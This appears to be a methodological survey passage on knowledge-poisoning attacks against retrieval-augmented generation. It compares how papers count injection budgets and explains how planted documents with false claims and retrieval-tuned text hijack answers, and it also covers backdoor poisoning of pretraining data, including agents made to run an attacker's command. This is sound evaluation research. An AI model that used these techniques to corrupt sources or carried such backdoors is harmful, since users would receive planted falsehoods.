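# Matched attack budgets: comparing document-injection attacks on retrieval-augmented generation by the number of documents injected per target

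## How planted documents attack a retrieval-based question-answering system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a question-answering system looks up a few documents for each question in a collection called the corpus, and a language model reads them before it answers. Operators use RAG to keep answers current without retraining the model and to tie answers to sources. RAG also gives anyone who can add documents to the corpus a way to change the answers.

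Researchers study this weakness under names such as knowledge poisoning and corpus poisoning. In the usual experiment, an attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds one or more documents designed to make the system give that answer when someone asks the question. Each pair of question and false answer is a target. The number of documents the attacker may add for each target is the injection budget, N. Published attacks use different budgets, often five or one, and readers compare their success rates. Whether that comparison is meaningful depends on how N affects the system.

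### One question, with and without injected documents

Take the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", an example from Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an attack that later papers routinely use as a baseline and that appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The corpus in their default test holds 2,681,468 short texts from Wikipedia and belongs to Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real Google searches. A component called the retriever turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and does the same with the question. It then computes a similarity score for every text:

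S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a text, f_Q and f_T are the encoders that turn them into vectors, and Sim measures how close two vectors are, usually by dot product or cosine. The retriever keeps the k texts with the highest scores, which together form the context. The number k is called the retrieval depth and is 5 in the default test. The system passes the context and the question to the language model with an instruction to answer from the context. Ordinarily, the model answers "Sam Altman".

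Now suppose the attacker wants the answer "Tim Cook" and adds five short documents about Apple's chief executive moving to OpenAI, changing nothing else. The retriever scores the new documents along with the millions of old ones. If the new ones score highest, they take all five places in the context, and the model never reads the clean documents about Sam Altman that are still in the corpus.

Five injected documents can fill a five-document context if they all rank high enough, while a single one, even if ranked first, shares the context with four clean documents. Those clean documents vary in how much they help the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked the top five texts for 50 Natural Questions queries in a system that was not under attack. For most queries, fewer than three of the five supported the correct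 answer. A single injected document is therefore often retrieved alongside one or two documents that contradict it and some that are irrelevant.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this literature can write to the corpus and do very little else. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, state the limits most plainly: the attacker appends documents, cannot delete or edit the clean ones, and cannot change the retriever, the language model or the question. The last restriction keeps some published attacks out of the comparison altogether. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, excluded one attack from their benchmark because its attacker has to insert a trigger into the user's own query. (Baolei Zhang is first author of both this benchmark and the single-document attack paper above, whose attack has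 the name CorruptRAG.)

Zou and colleagues name several ways an attacker could get write access to the corpus: editing Wikipedia pages that later feed it, publishing fake news if it draws on the open web, or working inside the company that owns it if it is private. They cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Lu and colleagues assume write access and do not say which real deployments grant it.

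In PoisonedRAG, the attacker can add documents to the corpus but cannot read it, and he cannot inspect or query the language model. His knowledge of the retriever depends on his level of access. With black-box access, he can neither see the retriever's parameters nor query it; white-box access lets him read the parameters but not change them. An attacker can have white-box access if a system runs a retriever that anyone can download, as ChatRTX, a RAG product from the chipmaker NVIDIA, does by default. White-box access made little difference in PoisonedRAG's default tests. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of injected documents that reached the context from 96% to 100%, and on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several documents, the share was already 100% with black-box access.

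Another, smaller difference in assumptions is that the CorruptRAG attacker knows the correct answer to each target question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that he can get it by asking the system the question beforehand, which seems slightly inconsistent with their assumption that he has no direct access to the model.

### The two conditions an injected document must meet

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions from the pipeline. The retrieval condition is that an injected document must rank among the k texts that the retriever passes to the model. The generation condition is that the document must lead the model to give the target answer. They test the generation condition by checking whether the model gives that answer when the injected document is its only context. The CorruptRAG paper uses nearly the same two conditions, which it calls Criterion I and Criterion II.

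The conditions can conflict, because a document that only repeated the question would match it almost perfectly but give the model no reason to answer "Tim Cook". PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text in each document. A language model writes the first piece, which states the false claim in roughly 30 words, and the attacker has it rewritten if it fails the working test. The second piece is meant to raise the similarity score. A black-box attacker bases it on the wording of the question, while a white-box attacker tunes it against the retriever's parameters.

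The baselines in the same paper, which all used five documents per target, are evidence that both conditions matter. On Natural Questions, documents that only repeated the question all reached the context, but the false answer appeared for only 3% of targets. Strings that the attacker optimised against a language model, without regard to retrieval, never reached the context, and the false answer appeared for 2%. Documents containing only the false claim reached the context about half the time and succeeded on 69% of targets. The claim alone was enough on HotpotQA, where 99% of these documents reached the context and the attack succeeded every time. The retrieval condition sometimes takes almost no extra effort to meet, because a text about the right subject already resembles the question.

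PoisonedRAG's failures also fall into these categories. For "Who wrote the song what child is this?", the context included a clean text alongside the injected ones, and GPT-4 named the correct author. For a chemistry question, the injected document itself mentioned the correct name, the acetate ion, before the false one, and GPT-3.5 answered correctly.

Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. The retrieval condition clearly is, since a document outside the context cannot affect the answer. The working test for generation is closer to a rule of thumb. A document that succeeds as the whole context can still fail alongside four clean ones, and several documents that would each fail alone might succeed together. Much of the effect of N arises during generation, and PoisonedRAG's tests show success rising with N until N reaches k.

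### A warning about letters

The papers do not share a notation, and the clashes fall on exactly the quantities that matter.

| Source | Documents injected per target | Retrieval depth | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG | N | k | M |
| Lu and colleagues, ToxicRAG | fixed at one | k | M |
| Zhang and colleagues, CorruptRAG | fixed at one | N | size of the query set |
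| Zhang and colleagues, benchmark | M | K | size of the query set |

In PoisonedRAG, "N = 5" means five injected documents, but in CorruptRAG it can mean a context of five documents. From here on, N is the injection budget, k the retrieval depth and M the number of targets, whatever letters a source uses.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targets for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer:

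ASR = (number of targets answered with the chosen false answer) / M

Other wrong answers and refusals do not count as successes. When the benchmark team ran black-box PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, a set of Bing search queries, the system gave the target answer for 81% of targets, the correct answer for 6%, and neither for the remaining 13%. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports abstentions as a separate outcome because an attack can prevent a correct answer without producing the target one.

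ASR also has a floor slightly above zero, because a system can produce the target answer without the attacker's help. The optimised strings that never reached the context still had an ASR of 2%. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues discard from their benchmark any question for which the clean system already gives the target answer.

PoisonedRAG uses substring matching to judge whether an attack succeeded, counting a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the model's output. This takes little effort but errs in both directions. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 named John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then correctly credited Andrew Lloyd Webber, which counted as a success. On another question, the target was "2" and the model wrote "two", which counted as a failure. Zou and colleagues checked the method by reading the answers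 themselves, for five language models under both kinds of retriever access. The success rates they found by reading ranged from three points above the substring-matching rates to eight points below.

More recent papers tend to use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The benchmark uses GPT-4o-mini. Lu and colleagues also judge by meaning instead of exact wording, but by default their judge is the same model that writes the injected documents, which is not ideal. ASR is still useful, but the choice of judge can change it by eight points, which is large compared with the differences some papers report between attacks. ToxicRAG's margins over its strongest rival, for example, range from 0 to 11 points. When two success rates come from different judges, some of the gap may be due to the judges rather than the attacks.

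### Measuring retrieval, and the ceiling on F1

ASR mixes the two conditions together, so papers also measure retrieval separately. Precision is the share of the k documents in the context that are injected. Recall is the share of the N injected documents that reach the context. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Many papers report F1 as the single figure for how well an attack gets its documents retrieved, and there it misleads. Let r be the number of the target's own injected documents that reach the context. Precision is then r/k and recall is r/N. Putting these into the formula gives

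F1 = 2r / (N + k)

Now r cannot exceed N, because the attacker has only N documents for the target, and it cannot exceed k, because the context has only k places. The highest possible score is therefore

F1 ceiling = 2 · min(N, k) / (N + k)

For a system with k = 5 the ceiling moves with the budget as follows.

| N | Highest possible F1 at k = 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.89 |
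| 5 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.67 |

When the system retrieves k = 5 documents per question, an attack that injects one document per target has an F1 of 0.33 even if that document is always retrieved. The claim-only documents in PoisonedRAG's comparison scored higher, 0.48 on Natural Questions with N = 5 injected per target, although on average only 2.4 of the five were retrieved. F1 scores therefore cannot be compared across injection budgets or retrieval depths. When N equals k, precision, recall and F1 are the same number, so PoisonedRAG reports only F1 in its main results.

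Readers can also use the ceiling to infer an attack's budget. In the benchmark, CorruptRAG has an F1 of 1.00 on HotpotQA at k = 5. Only N = 5 allows that score, so the benchmark must have given CorruptRAG five documents per target, although it is designed to work with one.

The derivation assumes that a paper counts only documents written for the target in question. ToxicRAG's retrieval code counts every injected document that is retrieved, including those written for other targets, so r can exceed N.

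Pereira and colleagues use Poison@k, which records whether at least one injected document is in the context. It can reach 100% at any budget, though a larger N still makes it easier to get an injected document retrieved. They also record how high the injected document ranks and how far its similarity score is above or below that of the best clean document. Across 432 configurations, a retriever that follows links between related documents lowered Poison@k by 17 points relative to BM25, a standard keyword method, while one that compares vectors lowered it by 4. Raising the retrieval depth k from 2 to 5 added 9 points. A retrieval score therefore depends on the retriever and the depth as well as the attack, and it will not carry over unchanged to another system.

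### Why N is a cost to the attacker

Matching budgets matters mainly if extra documents make an attack harder or riskier. In the CorruptRAG paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that injecting enough documents to outnumber the clean evidence takes effort and resources, and that injecting more documents raises the risk of detection.

Writing extra documents takes an attacker little effort. PoisonedRAG needed between one and three GPT-4 queries on average to produce each document, and assembling it took almost no time in the black-box setting and under 30 seconds in the white-box setting. Going from one document to five therefore adds little work. Getting them into the corpus is harder, because five documents may need five page edits or posts, and each has to survive until the system copies its sources. An attacker who can plant only one document cannot make up for the other four with more computing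 time.

The risk of detection is harder to measure. More documents on one subject give moderators and filters more chances to detect the attack, but only if moderators are looking and the filters are suited to the task. A filter for exact duplicates did not lower PoisonedRAG's success, because its documents are all worded differently. Lu and colleagues do not assume that every deployment detects repeated insertions. They treat the one-document budget as a separate threat model for settings where the attacker has only one opportunity to write per target.

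## What counts as an injection budget

PoisonedRAG's attacker injects five documents per target. An evaluator can also express this budget as the total number of documents the attacker adds, that total as a fraction of the corpus size, or the share of the context that the attacker wrote. These figures can differ by several orders of magnitude for a single attack, and two attacks with equal budgets in one unit usually have unequal budgets in another.

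### One attack in four units

With M targets and N documents for each, the attacker adds M·N documents in total. If the corpus held D clean documents before the attack, then

share of the corpus = M·N / (D + M·N)

The share of the retrieved context made up of injected documents is the retrieval precision, if it counts every injected document, including any that were injected for another target and retrieved by accident. The number of injected documents counted this way is the effective budget.

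Five documents injected for one target (N = 5) make up about 0.00019% of the Natural Questions corpus (D = 2,681,468 texts). If the system retrieves five texts per question (k = 5) and all five injected documents outrank the clean texts, they make up 100% of the retrieved text given to the language model. PoisonedRAG came close to this in Zou and colleagues' black-box test, where the system gave the false answer for 97% of targets.

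| Unit | One target | One trial of ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per target | 5 | 5 |
| Documents in total | 5 | 50 |
| Share of the corpus | 0.00019% | 0.0019% |
| Share of each context, at most | 100% | 100% |

Zou and colleagues ran ten trials of ten questions each, for a total of 100 targets and 500 documents. A reader could fairly quote the budget as 5 documents per question, 50 per trial or 500 overall. The overall total depends mostly on how many questions the experimenters chose to test. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of RAG defences and found between 33 and 12,576 target questions per dataset, with 100 the most common figure. At five documents per question, the totals would range from 165 to 62,880, even though the attack on each question would be the same.

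The share of the corpus has a similar problem. The same five documents are 0.0001% of the HotpotQA corpus and 0.00006% of the MS-MARCO corpus, because those collections are larger. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 99% of targets on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, so its success does not follow the share. Keeping corpus shares equal would mean allowing 16 documents per target on MS-MARCO, more than three times what the context can hold.

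Authors do not always say what a poisoning rate is a share of. *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for settings with a "low poisoning rate", meaning that far fewer documents are injected than retrieved, so the rate is a share of the context. In work on training data, the same phrase means a share of the training set. At k = 5, one injected document is 20% of the context but, on Natural Questions, 0.00004% of the corpus.

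In RIPRAG, the budget also depends on when documents are counted. The attacker trains a small language model to write the documents by injecting candidates into the target system, asking the question and checking whether the false answer appears. The stated budget of one or three documents per target covers a single attempt and excludes documents injected during training. Xi and colleagues let the attacker inject documents and chat with the system but do not list deletion among its abilities, so the failed candidates would presumably stay in the corpus.

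Kumar and Sahaym's threat model also includes the number of identities the attacker controls. Five documents from one account and five from five accounts are the same budget in all four units, but a moderator who can block accounts could remove the first set much more easily.

### Why evaluators fix a budget at all

Researchers studying adversarial images settled on a budget years earlier. An attacker alters an image's pixels so that a classifier mislabels it. An attacker with no limit could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, changing the label without exposing any weakness in the classifier. Researchers therefore cap the change, often by limiting how much any pixel value may change.

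In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made this cap part of the threat model that a paper should state. They wrote the guide when stronger attacks kept breaking newly published defences. They recommended plotting attack success against the size of the permitted change, and checking that success rises as the cap loosens and eventually reaches 100%. If it does not, the attack is faulty and the defence may only look strong. Public leaderboards such as RobustBench have since ranked image classifiers at a common cap.

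In image attacks, a tight enough cap on pixel changes ensures that a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so a classifier that labels it "dog" is wrong. The number of injected documents, N, has no comparable boundary. It has to stand for effort or exposure, both of which depend on the deployment.

The second precedent is closer to RAG because it concerns attackers who tamper with a model's training data. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) observed that researchers had not tested these attacks in consistent or realistic settings, even when the attacks had identical goals. When they tested the attacks rigorously, they found that success was highly sensitive to the set-up. They concluded that existing methods may not carry over to realistic conditions, and built standard benchmarks in response. Their finding suggests that matching N alone is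 not enough, because the budget is only one part of a test's set-up.

### Counts and percentages in training data

Later work on training-data attacks has examined which unit to use for the budget. Earlier studies of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, set the attacker's budget as a percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more text, so the same percentage amounts to more documents.

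Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of documents fixed instead. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, producing gibberish) that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase.

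The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the percentage was roughly twenty times smaller. For the largest model, 0.1% of the training text would be some 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues conclude that researchers should analyse poisoning by the absolute number of documents.

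Souly and colleagues' result holds for one behaviour at a time, and they say that more complex behaviours may need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder one, a backdoor that makes a command-line agent run the attacker's command. It states the budget as a share of 100 billion training tokens. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, ten times what Souly and colleagues needed, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command on 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 tries was enough for a prompt to count. At 0.1%, the figure was 20%. These are single training runs, and a middle setting of 0.01% scored only 0.8%, so the small numbers are noisy. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the number and percentage of poisoned documents rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does suggest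 that the number of documents needed is not 250 for every kind of backdoor.

A fixed count can also produce very different results depending on the clean data around it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. They kept 5,000 poisoned examples fixed and added up to 100,000 clean examples in the same format but without the trigger, which raised the model's rate of answering in German when the trigger was present from 0% to 72%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and was zero when all were. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast with clean examples helps the model associate the behaviour with the trigger rather than the task. Some minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary.

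This may not contradict Souly and colleagues, although they also ran fine-tuning tests and found that raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed success. For every poisoned example, their training sets always included one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The training data therefore already contained the contrast between harmful questions with and without the trigger, and adding more unrelated data made little difference.

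Percentages are still the natural unit when the harm is general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text than a matched clean model, and finds that this gap follows an approximate power law in the share of corrupted tokens. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) also sets its budgets as shares of tokens. In a model with 65 million parameters, raising the budget from 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens increased the shift towards the attacker's preferred answer from 3.0 to 18.6 points.

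The figure of 250 does not carry over to RAG because a retrieval corpus works differently from a training set. During training, every document the model sees, poisoned or clean, can adjust the weights. In RAG, at most k documents directly inform any one answer, and the rest of the corpus matters only by competing for those places. Training has no equivalent limit. Five injected documents can succeed in a corpus of 2.7 million because the retriever ranks texts and does not average them. This is also why a single document is sometimes enough in RAG, while 100 were too few in pretraining. In both settings, though, the poisoned percentage of a very large collection is a poor measure of how hard the attack was.

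### Attacks without a list of targets

Counting documents per target presupposes a list of targets, and several published attacks do not have one.

Some attacks target any question that contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Kumar and Sahaym list at least one of these among the attacks that need only one document. CorruptRAG also injects one document, but that document targets a single question. Listing both at N = 1 would ignore the trigger attack's wider reach. Dividing its one document by the number of questions that contain the trigger would not fix this, because nobody knows how many such questions users will ask.

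Other attacks are query-blind, meaning the attacker writes the documents without knowing any question. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, argues that only these attacks are realistic. It says that attacks that depend on the question require the attacker to watch conversations as they happen and to write and inject a document in time, so an operator could stop them by freezing the corpus. This seems too strong for PoisonedRAG, whose attacker can pick a question someone is likely to ask and plant the documents weeks ahead. But the attacker still has to guess the question, and a budget per target doesn't account for wrong guesses.

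Some attacks fall between these cases because they share documents across a long list of known questions. An evaluator can still divide the total number of documents by the number of questions, but the average may not match the count for any one question, since one document may serve fifty questions and another none.

### Forty documents for a whole topic

Topic-level attacks have a subject but no list of questions, and *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) had to convert between the two kinds of budget to run its comparison. Its attacker wants a system to recommend a chosen product or other entity whenever users ask for advice on a topic, such as healthcare or personal finance. The system searches its corpus with HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), an index that links similar documents in a graph and follows the links instead of scoring every text. The search therefore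 has to reach an injected document before that document can compete on similarity.

Chen and colleagues used a budget of 40 or 60 documents per topic and tested each topic with 5,000 questions that the attacker had not seen. That is 0.008 or 0.012 documents per question, but the ratio would have been half as large if they had generated 10,000 questions.

PoisonedRAG needs a question to run, because each of its documents contains one. Chen and colleagues sampled 10 questions for the smaller budget and 15 for the larger from a separate pool of 1,500, then wrote four documents for each question, all supporting the same claim as the topic attack's documents. The results below are for the unseen questions, with 40 documents and Llama 3.1-8B as the language model. "Reached" is the share of questions with at least one injected document in the five-document context, and "succeeded" is the share of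 answers that promoted the attacker's entity through the attacker's claim.

| Documents in the corpus | PoisonedRAG: reached | PoisonedRAG: succeeded | Topic attack: reached | Topic attack: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 5.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 41.3% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 0.05% | 78.1% | 32.8% |
| 2 million | 0.4% | 0.02% | 72.5% | 29.5% |

The totals match, but the conversion puts PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage in two ways. The larger disadvantage is that the test set doesn't include the questions its documents were built around. In a preliminary experiment with those questions, at least one injected document reached the context every time.

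The other is the choice of four documents per question. PoisonedRAG is designed to fill the context when a user asks a particular question, and several documents on that question help it do so. They help less with topic coverage, because a question already counts as reached when one document is in the context. One document for each of 40 questions would have spread the same total over four times as many starting points. PoisonedRAG's native budget is five documents per question, which would have divided both totals evenly, into 8 and 12 questions.

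The sampling probably adds noise as well. At 500,000 documents and a budget of 40, PoisonedRAG reached 5.6% of questions in the runs with Llama and 9.2% in those with Qwen3-30B, a second language model, even though the language model takes no part in retrieval. In the Qwen runs, the rate fell to 5.5% when the budget rose to 60. The sample of questions may have affected the rate more than the twenty extra documents did.

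A conversion more favorable to PoisonedRAG is unlikely to reverse the order. Even if spreading the documents out had quadrupled PoisonedRAG's reach, it would have reached only about 22% of questions in the smallest of these corpora and under 2% in the largest. The topic attack still reached 60.8% of questions in the corpus of 2 million after Chen and colleagues randomly deleted 20 of its 40 documents. The topic attack is clearly better for an attacker who does not know the questions, but the size of its lead is less certain.

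Matching the number of documents per target would instead favor PoisonedRAG. Given a known question and five documents, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 91% to 99% of targets in its own default tests, while the topic attack, with eight times as many documents, did not exceed about 45% on any corpus. The corpora, models and definitions of success all differ, so these results indicate only the direction of the difference. Giving PoisonedRAG four documents for every test question would take 20,000 documents per topic, 500 times the topic attack's smaller budget, and would require the attacker to know all 5,000 questions in advance. Each conversion is fair to one kind of attacker, so anyone comparing the attacks has to state which kind they assume.

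Chen and colleagues also had to convert their other baseline, Topic-FlipRAG, which normally edits documents already in the corpus. To fit the rule that an attacker may only add documents, they edited texts from MS-MARCO and injected the results into the Wikipedia corpus as new documents. This turned forty edits into forty additions, which is not obviously the same budget, because an edit also removes a clean document that would compete for retrieval.

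### The best case for each unit

Documents per target is the right unit when the attacker knows the question. It limits how many of the k retrieved places the attacker can fill, and it does not change with the number of questions in the test. It also depends fairly little on corpus size, as long as each document closely matches its question. Like any document count, it ignores document length.

The total number of injected documents is the closest measure of an attacker's practical limit, which is how many pages he can edit or accounts he can post from. It is also the only count that applies to topic-level, trigger-based and query-blind attacks alike. But it is meaningful only for a fixed set of test questions, since 40 documents may be a lot for ten questions and very few for 5,000.

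The share of the corpus is a more useful measure than its reputation suggests when injected documents are not tailored to the question. In preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues, PoisonedRAG's documents reached 90.8% of unseen questions in a corpus of 10,000 texts but only 9.6% in one of 100,000, because more clean texts were competing on the same topic. The share also indicates how likely a random audit is to find an injected document. An operator who reads 10,000 random texts from the Natural Questions corpus has about a 2% chance of encountering at least one of five injected documents.

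The poisoned share of the context suits tests of the language model alone, or of a defence that acts after retrieval. For example, one evaluation in Kumar and Sahaym's survey tests a detector called D-SCAN by replacing two documents out of five with poisoned ones, so the share is 40% for every question. The share has a serious flaw as a budget for whole attacks, because the attacker chooses how many documents to inject, but the retriever determines how many of them reach the model. Matching two attacks on this share removes the difference in how well their documents are retrieved, and for some attacks that difference is most of their advantage.

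## How the number of injected documents changes the success rate

An attacker who can inject five documents for a known question usually succeeds more often than one who can inject only one. The gap was about 11 percentage points in one of the experiments below and more than 50 in another. Its size depends on what the extra documents do. They can push correct documents out of the context, outweigh the correct documents that remain, or give the attacker more chances to write one that works.

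### Pushing correct documents out

Suppose all N injected documents rank above every clean one. A correct document that ranked j-th before the attack now ranks (j + N)-th, and the retriever passes on only the first k. The correct document therefore stays in the context only if

j ≤ k − N

At k = 5, a correct document that originally ranked first (j = 1) is still retrieved, in last place, with four injected documents (N = 4), but not with five. One that originally ranked third is still retrieved at N = 2 but not at N = 3.

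The loss is sudden for any one question but looks gradual in an average over many questions, because the correct documents start at different ranks. If every question had exactly one correct document, equally likely to start in any of the five places, that document would still be in the context for 80% of questions at N = 1, 60% at N = 2 and none at N = 5.

Injected documents do not always rank first. If the correct document originally has rank j and a of the injected documents outrank it, its new rank is j + a. The model reads the top k documents, so it still reads the correct one if j + a ≤ k. For example, if only three of five injected documents outrank a correct document that started first, it drops to fourth place, and the model still reads it if k is at least 4.

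Injected documents displace most of the clean ones when N is close to k, and only a small share when k is much larger than N. At k = 20, five injected documents remove only the clean documents ranked 16th to 20th, which are probably the least useful.

### Outweighing the correct documents

Extra documents can also help the attacker when every correct document stays in the context. Let r be the number of injected documents the model reads and c the number of correct ones. The attacker's share of the evidence is then

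r / (r + c)

This ratio excludes irrelevant documents, so it differs from the injected share of the whole context. If the context holds one correct document, one injected document has a share of 50% and five have 83%. If it holds five correct documents, one injected document has a share of 17% and five have 50%.

Language models do not reliably follow the majority of documents, so the answer may not change as soon as r exceeds c. One confidently worded, specific document may influence the answer more than two vague ones, and the model also has knowledge from training, which the ratio does not measure.

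### More chances to write one that works

The third possibility is that documents vary in quality and the attacker needs only one good one. If each document succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.5, five documents would work 97% of the time.

Independence is a poor assumption here. The model reads the five documents together and gives one answer, so they are not separate attempts. The documents can share a flaw because the same language model usually writes all of them from the same instructions. Questions also differ in how easy they are to attack. Suppose half the questions are so easy for the model that no injected document succeeds, while any document succeeds on the other half. A single document then succeeds on 50% of targets, and so do five. The same 50% at N = 1 is compatible with anything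 from 50% to 97% at N = 5, depending on how much the attempts have in common. Documents can corroborate one another, which could raise success above what the formula gives.

The calculations below compare the three effects for a context of five documents. They assume that all injected documents rank above the others, that the only correct document ranked first before the injection, and that p is 0.5.

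| N | Is the correct document still in the context? | Attacker's share of the evidence | Chance that at least one independent attempt works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, in 2nd place | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Yes, in 3rd place | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | Yes, in 4th place | 75% | 88% |
| 4 | Yes, in 5th place | 80% | 94% |
| 5 | No | 100% | 97% |

All three effects favor the attacker as N grows, so a success rate that rises with N does not show which of them is responsible. An experiment can separate them only if it holds at least one constant.

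### PoisonedRAG: replacing clean documents one at a time

Zou and colleagues ran the oldest of these tests in PoisonedRAG. They varied N, the number of documents injected per target, while keeping k, the number of documents retrieved, fixed at 5. They found that success levelled off at a high rate once N reached 5, because the retriever could not return more than five injected documents.

They also varied k with N fixed at 5. Success was high while k was no larger than N, because nearly all the documents in the context were injected. It fell as k grew beyond N and clean documents entered the context. At k = 50, where the five injected documents made up about 10% of the context, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA targets, compared with 99% at k = 5. Raising N increased success again at these larger values of k. The value of N at which success stops rising therefore depends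 on k.

In a more controlled test in the same paper, Zou and colleagues removed the effect of document ranking by placing a fixed number of injected documents, from one to five, in a five-document context and filling any remaining places with clean texts. The table gives the black-box success rate for each number of injected documents, along with the rate that would be expected if each document were an independent attempt, calculated from the measured result for one document.

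| Injected documents among the five | Natural Questions: measured | If independent | HotpotQA: measured | If independent | MS-MARCO: measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 54% | 54% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 73% | 64% | 79% | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 84% | 86% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 90% | 93% | 88% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 94% |

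The white-box documents followed a similar course, from between 35% and 51% with one document to between 93% and 97% with five.

On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the formula for independent attempts comes within five points of every measured success rate. This good fit does not show that the attempts were independent, for two reasons. On HotpotQA, the formula overestimates the success rate by 15 points with two injected documents and by 12 with three, though nothing about that dataset obviously makes its documents less independent. And with 100 targets per dataset, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so several different curves would fit the same results.

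The last step, from four injected documents to five, is more informative. It removes the only remaining clean text, and it raised success by 10 points on Natural Questions and 12 on HotpotQA. If each document were an independent attempt, the gains would have been about 4 and 2 points. Displacement would produce the larger gains if the last clean text was often the correct one. However, every added document replaced a clean one, so each step also increased the attacker's share of the evidence. The test shows that the number of injected documents in the context strongly affects the success rate, but it doesn't show why.

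The same black-box attack's success rate was 46 to 55 percentage points higher with five documents in the context than with one. If a paper gives one attack five documents and another only one, a gap of about that size could therefore appear even when the documents are equally persuasive.

### MIRAGE: one document in a growing context

An alternative is to keep N at one and enlarge the context. A single injected document can displace only the last clean document in the context, and the attacker has no second attempt, so changes in success should mostly reflect the evidence around the injected document. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *MIRAGE* with a query-blind attacker. (This is a different paper from Chen, Wang and Zhang's study of topic-level attacks.) The attacker guesses likely questions, writes a document around them and revises it using feedback from substitute models.

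The test used BioASQ, a collection of questions on biomedical literature, and GPT-4o mini answered the questions. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers injected one document, asked a real question that they had not used to build the attack, and then restored the corpus. They gave the same guessed questions to an adapted version of PoisonedRAG.

The reported success rates appear to cover only trials in which the injected document reached the context. At k = 5, MIRAGE's reported rate is 78.3%, but its document reached the context in only 75.7% of trials. Multiplying the two gives the success rate over all trials.

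| Attack | k | Document reached the context | Success when it did | Success over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| MIRAGE | 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| MIRAGE | 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 5 | 69.6% | 56.3% | 39.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 10 | 84.3% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | 20 | 93.0% | 43.1% | 40.1% |

When the context grew from 5 documents to 20, the injected document's share of it fell from a fifth to a twentieth. The success rate in trials where the document was retrieved fell by about 15 points for MIRAGE and 13 for PoisonedRAG. This is consistent with clean evidence outweighing the injected document, but the fall is small compared with the fourfold drop in the document's share. Part of the fall may also come from the trials added at k = 20, where the injected document ranked between 6th and 20th,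 because a document that matches the question less closely may also answer it less directly.

Over all trials, neither attack's success rate fell. Retrieving more documents (a larger k) made each injected document easier to retrieve but less influential, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled out. In PoisonedRAG's own test, success fell once k exceeded N, because nearly all the injected documents in its default setting already reached the context at k = 5 and a larger k could only add clean texts. A query-blind attacker's documents often miss the context at k = 5, so a larger k helps more of them get in. The effect of k on a given budget therefore depends on how highly the injected documents rank.

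### LightRAG: a budget curve with the correct evidence left in

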